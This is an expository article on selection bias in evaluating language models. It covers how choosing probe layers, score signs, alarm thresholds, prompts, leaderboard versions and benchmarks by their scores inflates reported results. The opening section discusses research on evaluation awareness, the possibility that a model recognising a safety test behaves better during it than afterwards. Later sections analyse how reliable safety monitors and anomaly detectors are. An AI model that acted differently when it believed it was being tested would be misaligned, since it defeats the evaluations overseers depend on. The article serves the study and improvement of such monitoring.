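### 480 probes scored on one dataset

A language model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) examined whether Llama-3.3-70B internally distinguishes tests from real use. They trained one probe for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, 480 in all. They then scored every probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) and kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each training set. The six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829.

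Luck explains little of the higher scores. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) uses the standard error of a useless probe's AUROC to decide when a probe's result is distinguishable from chance. On 400 prompts, split equally between the classes, that standard error is 0.029, so the best of 480 useless, independent probes would have an average AUROC of about 0.59. The four best winners also all came from layers 23 and 24, which would be unlikely if the 80 layers were equally good. This clustering is not conclusive, because probes scored on the same prompts can share the same luck.

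The highest-scoring probe was trained on 280 SAD questions, which were 70% of the relevant ones, implying a total of 400. Nguyen and colleagues also list 400 SAD prompts in their evaluation data, so they may have scored this probe partly on prompts it was trained on. The runner-up, with an AUROC of 0.816, doesn't have this problem because it was trained on 203 simple questions, such as whether the model was aware of being tested.

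They compared the runner-up with three controls on the same SAD prompts. A random direction at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The random control is slightly too weak, because the probe's layer was chosen as the best of 80 and the control used only that layer. A fairer control would take the highest AUROC from random directions at all 80 layers, which would be about 0.57 by luck alone. It could be higher if the best direction picked up a real difference such as prompt length, but it would probably remain far below 0.816. The other two controls check whether the probe relies on surface features. Neither feature explains the result by itself, though a classifier combining many such features might come closer.

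Nguyen and colleagues then tested the six winning probes, with the thresholds they had set on SAD, on nearly 3,900 questions from three other benchmarks and 1,500 prompts from two collections of instructions and user requests. The probe trained on simple questions did best overall, so they used it for the rest of the study. This means they also used the validation data for selection, but with only six candidates and more than 5,000 prompts, the choice should inflate the winner's measured accuracy by less than one percentage point.

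Benchmark questions differ from user requests in topic and layout as well as in purpose, so it is harder to know which of these differences the probe detected. Nguyen and colleagues found that the probe sometimes classified a user's request as a test when the request resembled a benchmark maths problem.

### Why choosing a layer can add so little

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured how much choosing the best layer inflates a probe's reported accuracy. They trained probes to read spelling information, such as a word's last letter, from the activations of 16 language models, trying 12 layers per model with three-fold cross-validation. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best accuracy on the other two folds and measured its accuracy on the test fold. Choosing the layer with the best accuracy on all three folds instead raised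 the reported accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. They had decided in advance to revise their earlier results only if the difference exceeded 0.03 and tended to grow with model depth.

The small figure is about what we should expect from so few candidates. Most tasks had about 800 examples, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, picking the best would inflate its measured accuracy by about 2.3 points. But each layer of these models adds its output to a running total passed to the next layer, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and their probes tend to fail on the same examples. A correlation of 0.75 between the errors would halve the inflation. Layers that are clearly worse reduce it further, because they have little chance of being picked.

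The accuracies used to choose the layer for a test fold came from probes trained partly on that fold, so the true inflation could be somewhat larger than measured. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run a fully nested version of the analysis.

Choosing the layer with the best measured AUROC can overstate a probe's performance more when labels are scarce. With 100 labeled texts and 80 layers whose probes all have a true AUROC of 0.8, the best measured AUROC would be too high by about 0.10 if the errors were independent across layers. Even if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, it would be too high by about 0.03.

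The engineer can avoid selection bias by choosing the layer on some of the data and scoring the probe on the rest. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, did this with a probe that had to identify which of nine sentences they had disturbed inside an untrained network. They chose the layer on two of three samples, scored the probe on the third, and repeated this with each sample held out in turn. They chose layer 60 all three times. The probe was right 30.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% when they shuffled the labels. They warn that the three scores are not independent, because each sample also helped to choose the layer for the other two.

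### A layer chosen on the wrong kind of text

The choice of layer can matter much more when the monitor will be used on a different kind of text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones in four small language models, using 400 textbook-style exam questions. They tested the probes on 100 other questions, each written in four styles, or registers: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinical note and internet slang. Each question appeared once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one.

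The measured drop in AUROC from textbook prose to the other three registers depended on how the layer was chosen.

| Texts used to choose the layer | Number of layers per model | Average gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Each register's own test texts | Up to four, one per register | 0.095 |
| The test texts of all four registers together | One | 0.080 |
| The textbook test texts only | One | 0.160 |

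An engineer who has labels only for textbook prose can use only the last rule. Choosing a separate layer for each register requires labels in every register and a monitor that can recognise the register of each new text.

Both rules use the same layer for textbook prose, so the textbook AUROC is the same under both. The difference between 0.095 and 0.160 therefore means that the AUROC on the other registers is 0.065 lower, on average, when the layer is chosen on textbook prose. Part of that loss is due to distribution shift, because the best layer for textbook prose may really be worse for clinical notes. The rest is due to selection bias, because when each register's layer is chosen on its own test texts, its score is the highest of several noisy ones and is therefore inflated.

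The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 0.065 comes from selection and how much from shift. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.03, and testing every second layer gives roughly 15 candidates per model. If the layers were equally good, choosing the best would inflate its AUROC by about 0.05 if their errors were independent and by about 0.03 if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. Neighbouring layers overlap, so their errors are correlated, and shift probably accounts for at least half of the 0.065. To measure the two parts properly, Mishra and colleagues would have to choose each register's layer on some of the questions and score it on others.

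Selection also makes the gap of 0.160 look somewhat larger than it is. The textbook score is the highest of about 15 on its own test texts, while the other registers are scored at a layer chosen for textbook prose, so the textbook score is more inflated. When each register is scored at its own best layer, all the scores are inflated and the effect on the gap largely cancels out.

Choosing one layer on all four registers gives the smallest gap, 0.080, only because the textbook score fell by more than the others. A compromise layer can't score higher on any register than that register's own best layer did on the same texts, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that this method gives the best monitor.

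Mishra and colleagues describe the choice of layer as stable because typically eight layers had confidence intervals that overlapped the best layer's. This suggests many layers do about equally well on that kind of text, but they may differ much more on another kind. More textbook questions would help find the best layer for textbook prose, but a team that expects clinical notes needs some labelled clinical notes.

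One of their comparisons between exam collections looks like a mistake. They report that choosing the layer separately for the MedMCQA set lowered its AUROC from 0.561 to 0.503. The highest score over all layers can't be lower than the score at any single layer, so either they chose the layer by a different rule there or one of the figures is wrong.

### Deciding which readings are suspicious

A trained probe gets its sign from its training labels. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, built their probes from the difference between average activations in test and deployment examples, and the probe they chose classified low readings as "test". Other monitors, such as anomaly detectors, have no such labels. An anomaly detector measures how far a text is from a collection of normal texts, so someone has to decide whether a large distance is suspicious.

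Choosing a score's sign after seeing its AUROC adds selection even with a single candidate. On 100 texts split evenly between two classes, a useless score has an average AUROC of 0.5. Reversing its sign whenever the AUROC falls below 0.5 raises that average to about 0.55. In a search through 32,768 latents, allowing either sign raised the highest AUROC for a useless latent only from 0.74 to 0.75.

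In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarized how a small model's activations change from layer to layer as it reads a text, then measured each text's distance from normal texts. Saghir fixed the direction in advance, always treating a larger distance as more suspicious. For four of the tasks, Saghir chose the measurements using three and scored the fourth. For Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and for ironic tweets, Saghir fixed the measurements before processing the test data. All the scores compare texts of similar length.

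| Texts to detect | AUROC with the direction fixed | AUROC with the better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Attempts to bypass a model's safety rules | 0.777 | 0.777 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.467 | 0.533 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.565 |
| Hate speech | 0.431 | 0.569 |
| Toxic conversations (ToxicChat) | 0.430 | 0.570 |

With the direction fixed, the detector did worse than chance on four of the six tasks, and all four confidence intervals were below 0.5. Choosing the better direction after the test would have made it look useful on all six. But Saghir found no clear reversals in ten earlier evaluations, where five results were above chance and five were inconclusive.

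The reversals happen because of how the texts are spread out. In the hate speech data, the hateful texts are centred farther from the reference than the normal ones but are packed more tightly together, so many of the scattered normal texts end up farther away than the hateful ones.

An engineer can legitimately reverse the score's sign if they use separate labelled texts to make that decision and then test the reversed score on fresh ones. But the right sign depends on the task. An engineer who learned from spam that large distances are suspicious would do worse than chance if they applied the same rule to hate speech.

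If labels are available, the engineer can also train a classifier, which can do better than reversing the score's sign. On held-out texts from ToxicChat and the hate speech data, Saghir's distance score had AUROCs of 0.457 and 0.444. Reversing the sign would raise these to 0.543 and 0.556, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same measurements reached 0.656 and 0.644.

### No false alarms in 200 texts

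The AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, but an alarm also needs a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized Youden's J, which is the share of positive examples caught minus the share of negative examples that set off the alarm. J gives the two rates equal weight. A threshold that catches 90% of harmful texts with a 10% false-alarm rate has a J of 0.80, while one that catches 70% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a J of about 0.70. Among a million harmless queries, the threshold with the higher J would raise 100,000 false alarms and the other 1,000.

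An engineer who wants few false alarms may therefore look for a monitor that raises none on the test texts. Suppose a latent has a true false-alarm rate of 1% and the engineer checks it on 200 harmless texts. The chance that it stays silent on all of them is

0.99^200 = 0.134,

or about 13%. If 10,000 latents all had this false-alarm rate, about 1,340 would be expected to have a perfect record. Any one of them would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless queries. If 100 harmful queries arrived alongside that million and the monitor caught every one, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

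The same problem can arise with a single probe if the engineer sets the threshold just above the highest reading on the 200 harmless texts. This guarantees that the probe raises no false alarms on those texts, but its true false-alarm rate averages about 0.5% and exceeds 1% about 13% of the time. If the engineer does this for many probes and keeps the one that catches the most harmful texts, the selection tends to favour probes that happened to give no high readings on the 200 harmless texts.

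To rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the engineer needs enough harmless texts that a monitor with this rate would stay silent on all of them at most 5% of the time:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299.

This applies to a monitor whose threshold was fixed before the test. If the engineer picks one of 32,768 latents because it made no errors on the test texts, the 5% needs a Bonferroni correction.

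| False-alarm rate to rule out | False alarms per million harmless queries | Texts needed for one fixed monitor | Texts needed for a winner among 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 1,333 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 13,400 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 | about 134,000 |

These numbers assume that the monitor raises no false alarms in the test, which is hard to achieve. A monitor that raises false alarms on 0.5% of harmless texts is well within the 1% limit, but it would raise at least one in a test of 299 texts about 78% of the time. With 2,000 texts, the engineer could allow up to 12 false alarms and still rule out a 1% rate. The same monitor would then pass about 79% of the time. Harmless texts are usually much easier to collect than examples of real misbehaviour, so a test of this size is often practical.

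The texts also have to resemble the queries the monitor will be used on. Rewording the prompts raised the false-alarm rate of Munigety's name-detecting latents from 1% to 4%, which would mean 30,000 more false alarms per million harmless queries. In the medical study, the cutoff that maximized Youden's J for one model, on a 0-to-1 scale, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the four registers, so a cutoff chosen on one register could be almost useless on another.

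Bajwa and Poesio compare probes on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, because they consider no threshold comparable between training methods or between familiar and new data. How often an alarm goes off does depend on the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues applied their SAD threshold to four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception, and the probe classified between 37% and 100% of each set as tests. A different threshold could have changed those percentages considerably, so the 37% result doesn't show that the model mistook the other 63% of that set for real requests.

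If harmful queries are rare, an engineer can estimate the installed monitor's false-alarm rate without labels. Nearly all alarms are then false, so the overall alarm rate on recent traffic is close to the false-alarm rate. If there are too many alarms, the engineer can raise the threshold, but needs labelled harmful examples to find out how many harmful queries the monitor would then miss.

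## Choosing a benchmark, metric or prompt by its score

People who never look inside a language model also select by score. A team may write fifty prompts, run each one on the same benchmark and keep the one with the highest accuracy. That prompt's score can be inflated because the benchmark's questions happened to suit it, and using more questions reduces the inflation.

Another team may have fifty benchmarks and want the one that best predicts an outcome, such as how often customers complain about a model. It correlates each benchmark's scores with the complaint rates of the models it has data on, and keeps the benchmark with the highest correlation. A benchmark can come out on top by chance, because of which models happened to be in the comparison. Adding questions to the benchmarks does little to fix this, because the team has too few models.

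### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Litao Hu and Yutong Tang studied the first kind of choice in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their experiments, a language model revises its own instruction to improve it. In each round, the model is given the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and it writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores all four on a selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction. Every round uses the same selection set.

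Hu and Tang ran this for 20 rounds with selection sets of 16, 64 or 256 questions, and measured the results on 600 fresh questions. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each starting instruction was a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and ran each setting eight times.

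| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The figures are in percentage points, and 1.5B and 7B are model sizes in billions of parameters. The final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on the other two tasks. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points although the model had not improved.

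We can check roughly whether the inflation fell as fast as it should. With s and e again standing for the standard deviations of the true values and the errors, the shrinkage factor implies

inflation = E(K) × e² / √(s² + e²).

Using sixteen times as many questions divides e by four. The inflation also falls by a factor of 4 if the candidates are equally good, and by a factor of about 16 if their true values vary much more than the errors. The reductions in the table are within this range, from a factor of 4 on GSM8K to about 13 on TREC. Close agreement shouldn't be expected, because the formula describes one choice on fresh data rather than 20 rounds on the same questions.

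### How much of the winner's lead was real

In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang also measured how much of the best rewrite's lead remained on questions that weren't used to pick it. They scored every rewrite on the 600 questions, picked the best of each round using a small random sample of those questions, and measured its lead over the round's average on the rest. When the sample had 16 questions, the winner's lead on the rest was only 1% to 51% of its lead on the sample, depending on the model and the task.

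The range is so wide because the spread of the rewrites' true accuracies varied a lot. For the 7B model, the standard deviation was 7.1 points on TREC but only 0.6 on Banking77. If the error on 16 questions were 7 points in both cases, the shrinkage factors would be about 0.5 and 0.01.

Most rewrites were also harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. With a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all the gain came in the first round. When Hu and Tang started that model from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from the loops with 16 questions were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2 points. Someone refining a prompt that already works would probably see a similar gap between reported and real gains.

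Because the loop reuses its selection set, an instruction that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and later rewrites have to beat that score. With 16 questions, the current instruction's inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten. The inflated score keeps out many harmful rewrites, but it may keep out good ones too. How much improvement is lost this way is hard to estimate, because most of the late rewrites that seemed better were ahead by too little to detect reliably with the 600 questions. Drawing a new selection set every round did not improve the final instruction in the one setting tested, which had only three runs.

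### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

If most rewrites are harmful and the scores are noisy, it seems sensible to demand stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang compared several stricter rules with greedy acceptance, which accepts any rewrite that raises the score.

| Rule | When it accepts the best rewrite | Real gain compared with greedy acceptance, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
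| Significance test | It beats the current instruction at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC (1.5B and 7B) |
| Select, then confirm | It wins on one half of the questions and then beats the current instruction on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
| Bayes rule | Its gain is still positive after a correction based on earlier runs | 2.1 points lower on average |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance, but neither rule showed any benefit.

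With so few questions, the significance test accepts almost no rewrites. It counts only the questions that exactly one of the two instructions gets right. If a rewrite corrects four wrong answers on 16 questions and introduces no new mistakes, its measured gain is 25 points. The test still rejects this rewrite, because one that was no better than the original would win all four of those questions with a probability of 1/16, which is above 5%. In eight runs with the 7B model on TREC, the test accepted one rewrite in total, while greedy acceptance accepted 19.

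On isolated decisions, the Bayes rule did about 0.8 points better per decision than greedy acceptance on fresh questions, mainly because it accepted far fewer rewrites. That advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because the current instruction's score is inflated by luck, which already leads greedy acceptance to accept fewer rewrites in later rounds.

### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two published programs that search for better prompts. GEPA rewrites a prompt after reviewing the mistakes it produced, and returns the version that scores best on a selection set reused throughout the search. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches it for the best one. Hu and Tang ran each program five times per setting and compared the gain on its selection set with the gain on 600 fresh questions.

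| Program and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gain was about the same with either selection set. Both versions had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, and a smaller selection set leaves more budget for trying new prompts. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256. Trying more prompts apparently made up for the noisier choice. It did not improve the forecast, which overstated the gain on TREC by 26.5 points in those longer runs. GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these results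 don't cast doubt on their published gains.

MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same list of instructions in both versions, so the smaller selection set didn't give it more candidates to try. The larger set roughly doubled its real gain on TREC, though each trial took sixteen times as much compute. Sixteen questions allow only 17 different scores, so ties are common. In three of the ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 returned the original prompt because it had tried it first.

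### An audit with 64 fresh questions

A little fresh data is enough to remove the average error from a loop's reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the instruction in place after 19 rounds on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 questions uses to score its candidates.

| How the loop with 16 questions reports its gain | Average error | Typical size of the error |
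|---|---|---|
| Its own selection set | 10.8 points too high | 15.5 points |
| Its own scores, corrected by a shrinkage factor | 0.7 points too high | 10.7 points |
| Audit with 64 fresh questions | 0 | 5.7 points |

An individual audit is still off by about 6 points, nearly as much as the average real gain of 6.2 points. An error of about that size is expected with 64 questions. If exactly one of the two instructions gives the right answer on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.2/64), or 5.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 500 questions. An audit of 64 questions is therefore enough to show that a claimed gain of 30 points is inflated, but not to distinguish a real gain of 3 points from none.

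### Scoring a shortlist after the search

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, proposed a method for the stage after a search, when a team has a shortlist of prompts and a separate pool of questions. They call it SIREN, and it works as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist.
2. Split the pool of questions into two halves at random.
3. Score the prompts on the first half and give each one a weight that rises with its score.
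4. Score the prompts on the second half and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with other random splits, and average the results.

In each split, the scores in step 4 come from questions that had no influence on the weights. A further calculation gives a confidence interval that accounts for both uses of each question.

In simulations with 500 questions and 50 equally good prompts, the best prompt's score was 4.3 points too high on average. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time. The rest lay entirely above it, even though they were wider than necessary. SIREN's intervals contained its true value 94% to 95% of the time.

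The results with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven open models on law and maths questions, and compared each reporting method with a reference value based on SIREN's weights. The best prompt's score exceeded that reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the search program. Most of this difference is probably not inflation, because the reference is close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, and the best prompt on a list is normally better than the average one. The weights were proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy got only about 10% more weight than one with 30%.

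For example, the best tuned prompt for the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on maths in one of the searches, while SIREN reported 16.2%. The researchers repeatedly picked the best prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. The score was again 19.6%, so hardly any of the 3.4-point difference was luck.

When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a target suited to it, the best prompt's score was only 0.22 points too high. This may be an underestimate, because they treated each prompt's accuracy on the whole pool as its true value and also used it to pick the best prompt. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is 1.4 points. The best of ten equally good prompts would then score about 2 points too high if their errors were independent, and about 1 point too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.75.

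A team that has already settled on one prompt can score that prompt on the separate pool. SIREN is more useful when the team still has to choose from the shortlist and has no other test questions. The team can make the weights steeper to bring the result closer to the score of the prompt it would use. But with an all-or-nothing choice among nearly tied prompts, SIREN's intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

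### Publishing the best of many private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models based on users' votes. They found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model there and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and the Arena's operators disputed the study.

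To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are 95% margins. Two identical copies would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. The best of 27 identical copies, each with as many votes as these two, would score about 21 points too high.

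Companies normally test versions that really differ, so the one with the highest score may actually be better. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Part of a 38-point lead like this would probably remain if new votes were collected. The total amount a company can gain is unclear from their simulations, because they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

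Private testing also lets a company collect more of the prompts that Arena users write. In one experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The model did improve at answering this kind of prompt, so the gain isn't selection bias. New Arena votes would confirm it, and only a different kind of test would show that it is narrow.

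The researchers recommend that the Arena publish the score of every version and limit how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Even publishing only the number of versions would let readers estimate how much the best of that many would gain by luck, and roughly correct for it. The Arena could also remove the inflation by basing the public score only on votes cast after the company has chosen a version.

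### Choosing a metric across a few dozen models

Suppose a team has 30 language models and knows how often each one misled its users last year. It also has 200 metrics that might predict this, such as benchmark scores or monitor readings. For each metric, the team calculates the correlation between the models' scores and how often they misled users, then keeps the metric with the highest correlation.

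The correlation between a useless metric and the outcome has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. With 30 models this is 0.19, which is large for a quantity that can't exceed 1. The table shows the expected highest correlation among useless metrics, assuming the metrics and the models are independent and the team decided in advance which direction counts as good.

| Models | Best of 20 useless metrics | Best of 200 useless metrics |
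|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The team would have only 30 points on its graph, one per model, even if every benchmark had a million questions. If one metric had a true correlation of 0.6 and the other 199 were useless, the team would pick a useless one about one time in five with 30 models, but almost never with 100.

Thirty models are rarely thirty independent examples, because many are versions of the same few base models and have similar scores and outcomes. If the 30 models came from eight families, the comparison might contain little more information than one with eight models, and the highest-scoring useless metric could then reach a correlation above 0.8 by chance.

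Model size causes a separate problem. Larger models do better on most benchmarks, so almost any benchmark will correlate with an outcome that improves with size. The correlation is real and may well hold in new models, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures anything specific to the outcome. Searches about basketball similarly correlated with flu because both rose in winter. The team can check whether size explains the correlation by comparing models of similar size, or by testing whether the benchmark predicts the outcome better than size alone does.

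To test the choice, the team can leave out one model family at a time, choose the metric again using the remaining models, and see how well it predicts outcomes in the family left out. It can also run a permutation test, shuffling the outcomes among the models. With so few models, both tests may show only that the data can't support a choice among 200 metrics. The team would then do better to pick two or three metrics for reasons other than their correlations, and test only those.

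### Measures that predict how well a network generalizes

Researchers had this problem earlier, when they looked for a quantity that predicts how well a trained neural network does on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that most papers proposing such a measure had tested it on only a small set of networks. They compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks trained with systematically different settings. Some measures failed surprisingly, and others looked promising.

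Across 10,000 independent networks, the best of 40 useless measures would reach a correlation of only about 0.02, so this kind of luck is no longer a concern. But the result can still depend on which settings the researchers varied. Jiang and colleagues checked whether a measure ranked networks correctly and averaged the results over many comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) objects that such averages can hide failures. For example, a measure with a good average might rank networks correctly when they differ in size but wrongly when they differ in how they were trained. The paper proposes judging a measure by its worst result over all the kinds of variation it is meant to explain.

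An average correlation can hide large differences between settings. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that a measure called Frobenius distance had a rank correlation of −0.34 with generalization when the networks differed in learning rate (the size of the steps in training), but +0.19 when they differed in weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. The average over the settings was only −0.08. Distribution shift weakened both correlations, which were −0.18 for learning rate and −0.02 for weight decay on data from a different source.

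Judging measures by their worst result doesn't remove selection bias. The lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low, but picking the measure with the highest minimum biases that minimum upward.

### Benchmarks for small experiments

Developers of large language models choose benchmarks in much the same way. Training a large model is expensive, so they compare ideas on small models first and need benchmarks whose results will carry over to large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI studied this in *Signal and Noise*, using 30 benchmarks and 375 open models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters.

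One study defines a benchmark's signal as its ability to separate better models from worse ones, and its noise as the random variation in a model's score from one training step to the next. Benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise were more reliable for decisions based on small models. Benchmarks with less noise also gave smaller errors in predicting larger models' scores from small models.

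The ratio is closely related to the shrinkage factor. If signal and noise are both standard deviations, a ratio of 3 means we should expect 90% of a model's measured lead to be real.

A developer can calculate the ratio without knowing how the large models turned out. Choosing a benchmark by its ratio therefore avoids a bias of choosing by correlation, which favours benchmarks that happened to match the outcome in a few models. But a high ratio shows only that a benchmark separates models consistently, and the difference it measures may be irrelevant. For example, a benchmark that scored models on answer length might have a high ratio.

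Heineman and colleagues also improved some benchmarks by dropping their noisiest parts. This is another choice based on measured scores, so the ratio of the remaining parts will tend to look better than it is, and a developer should recalculate it on models that didn't influence the choice. Their other remedy was to average results over several checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which avoids this problem because it reduces the noise without selecting anything.
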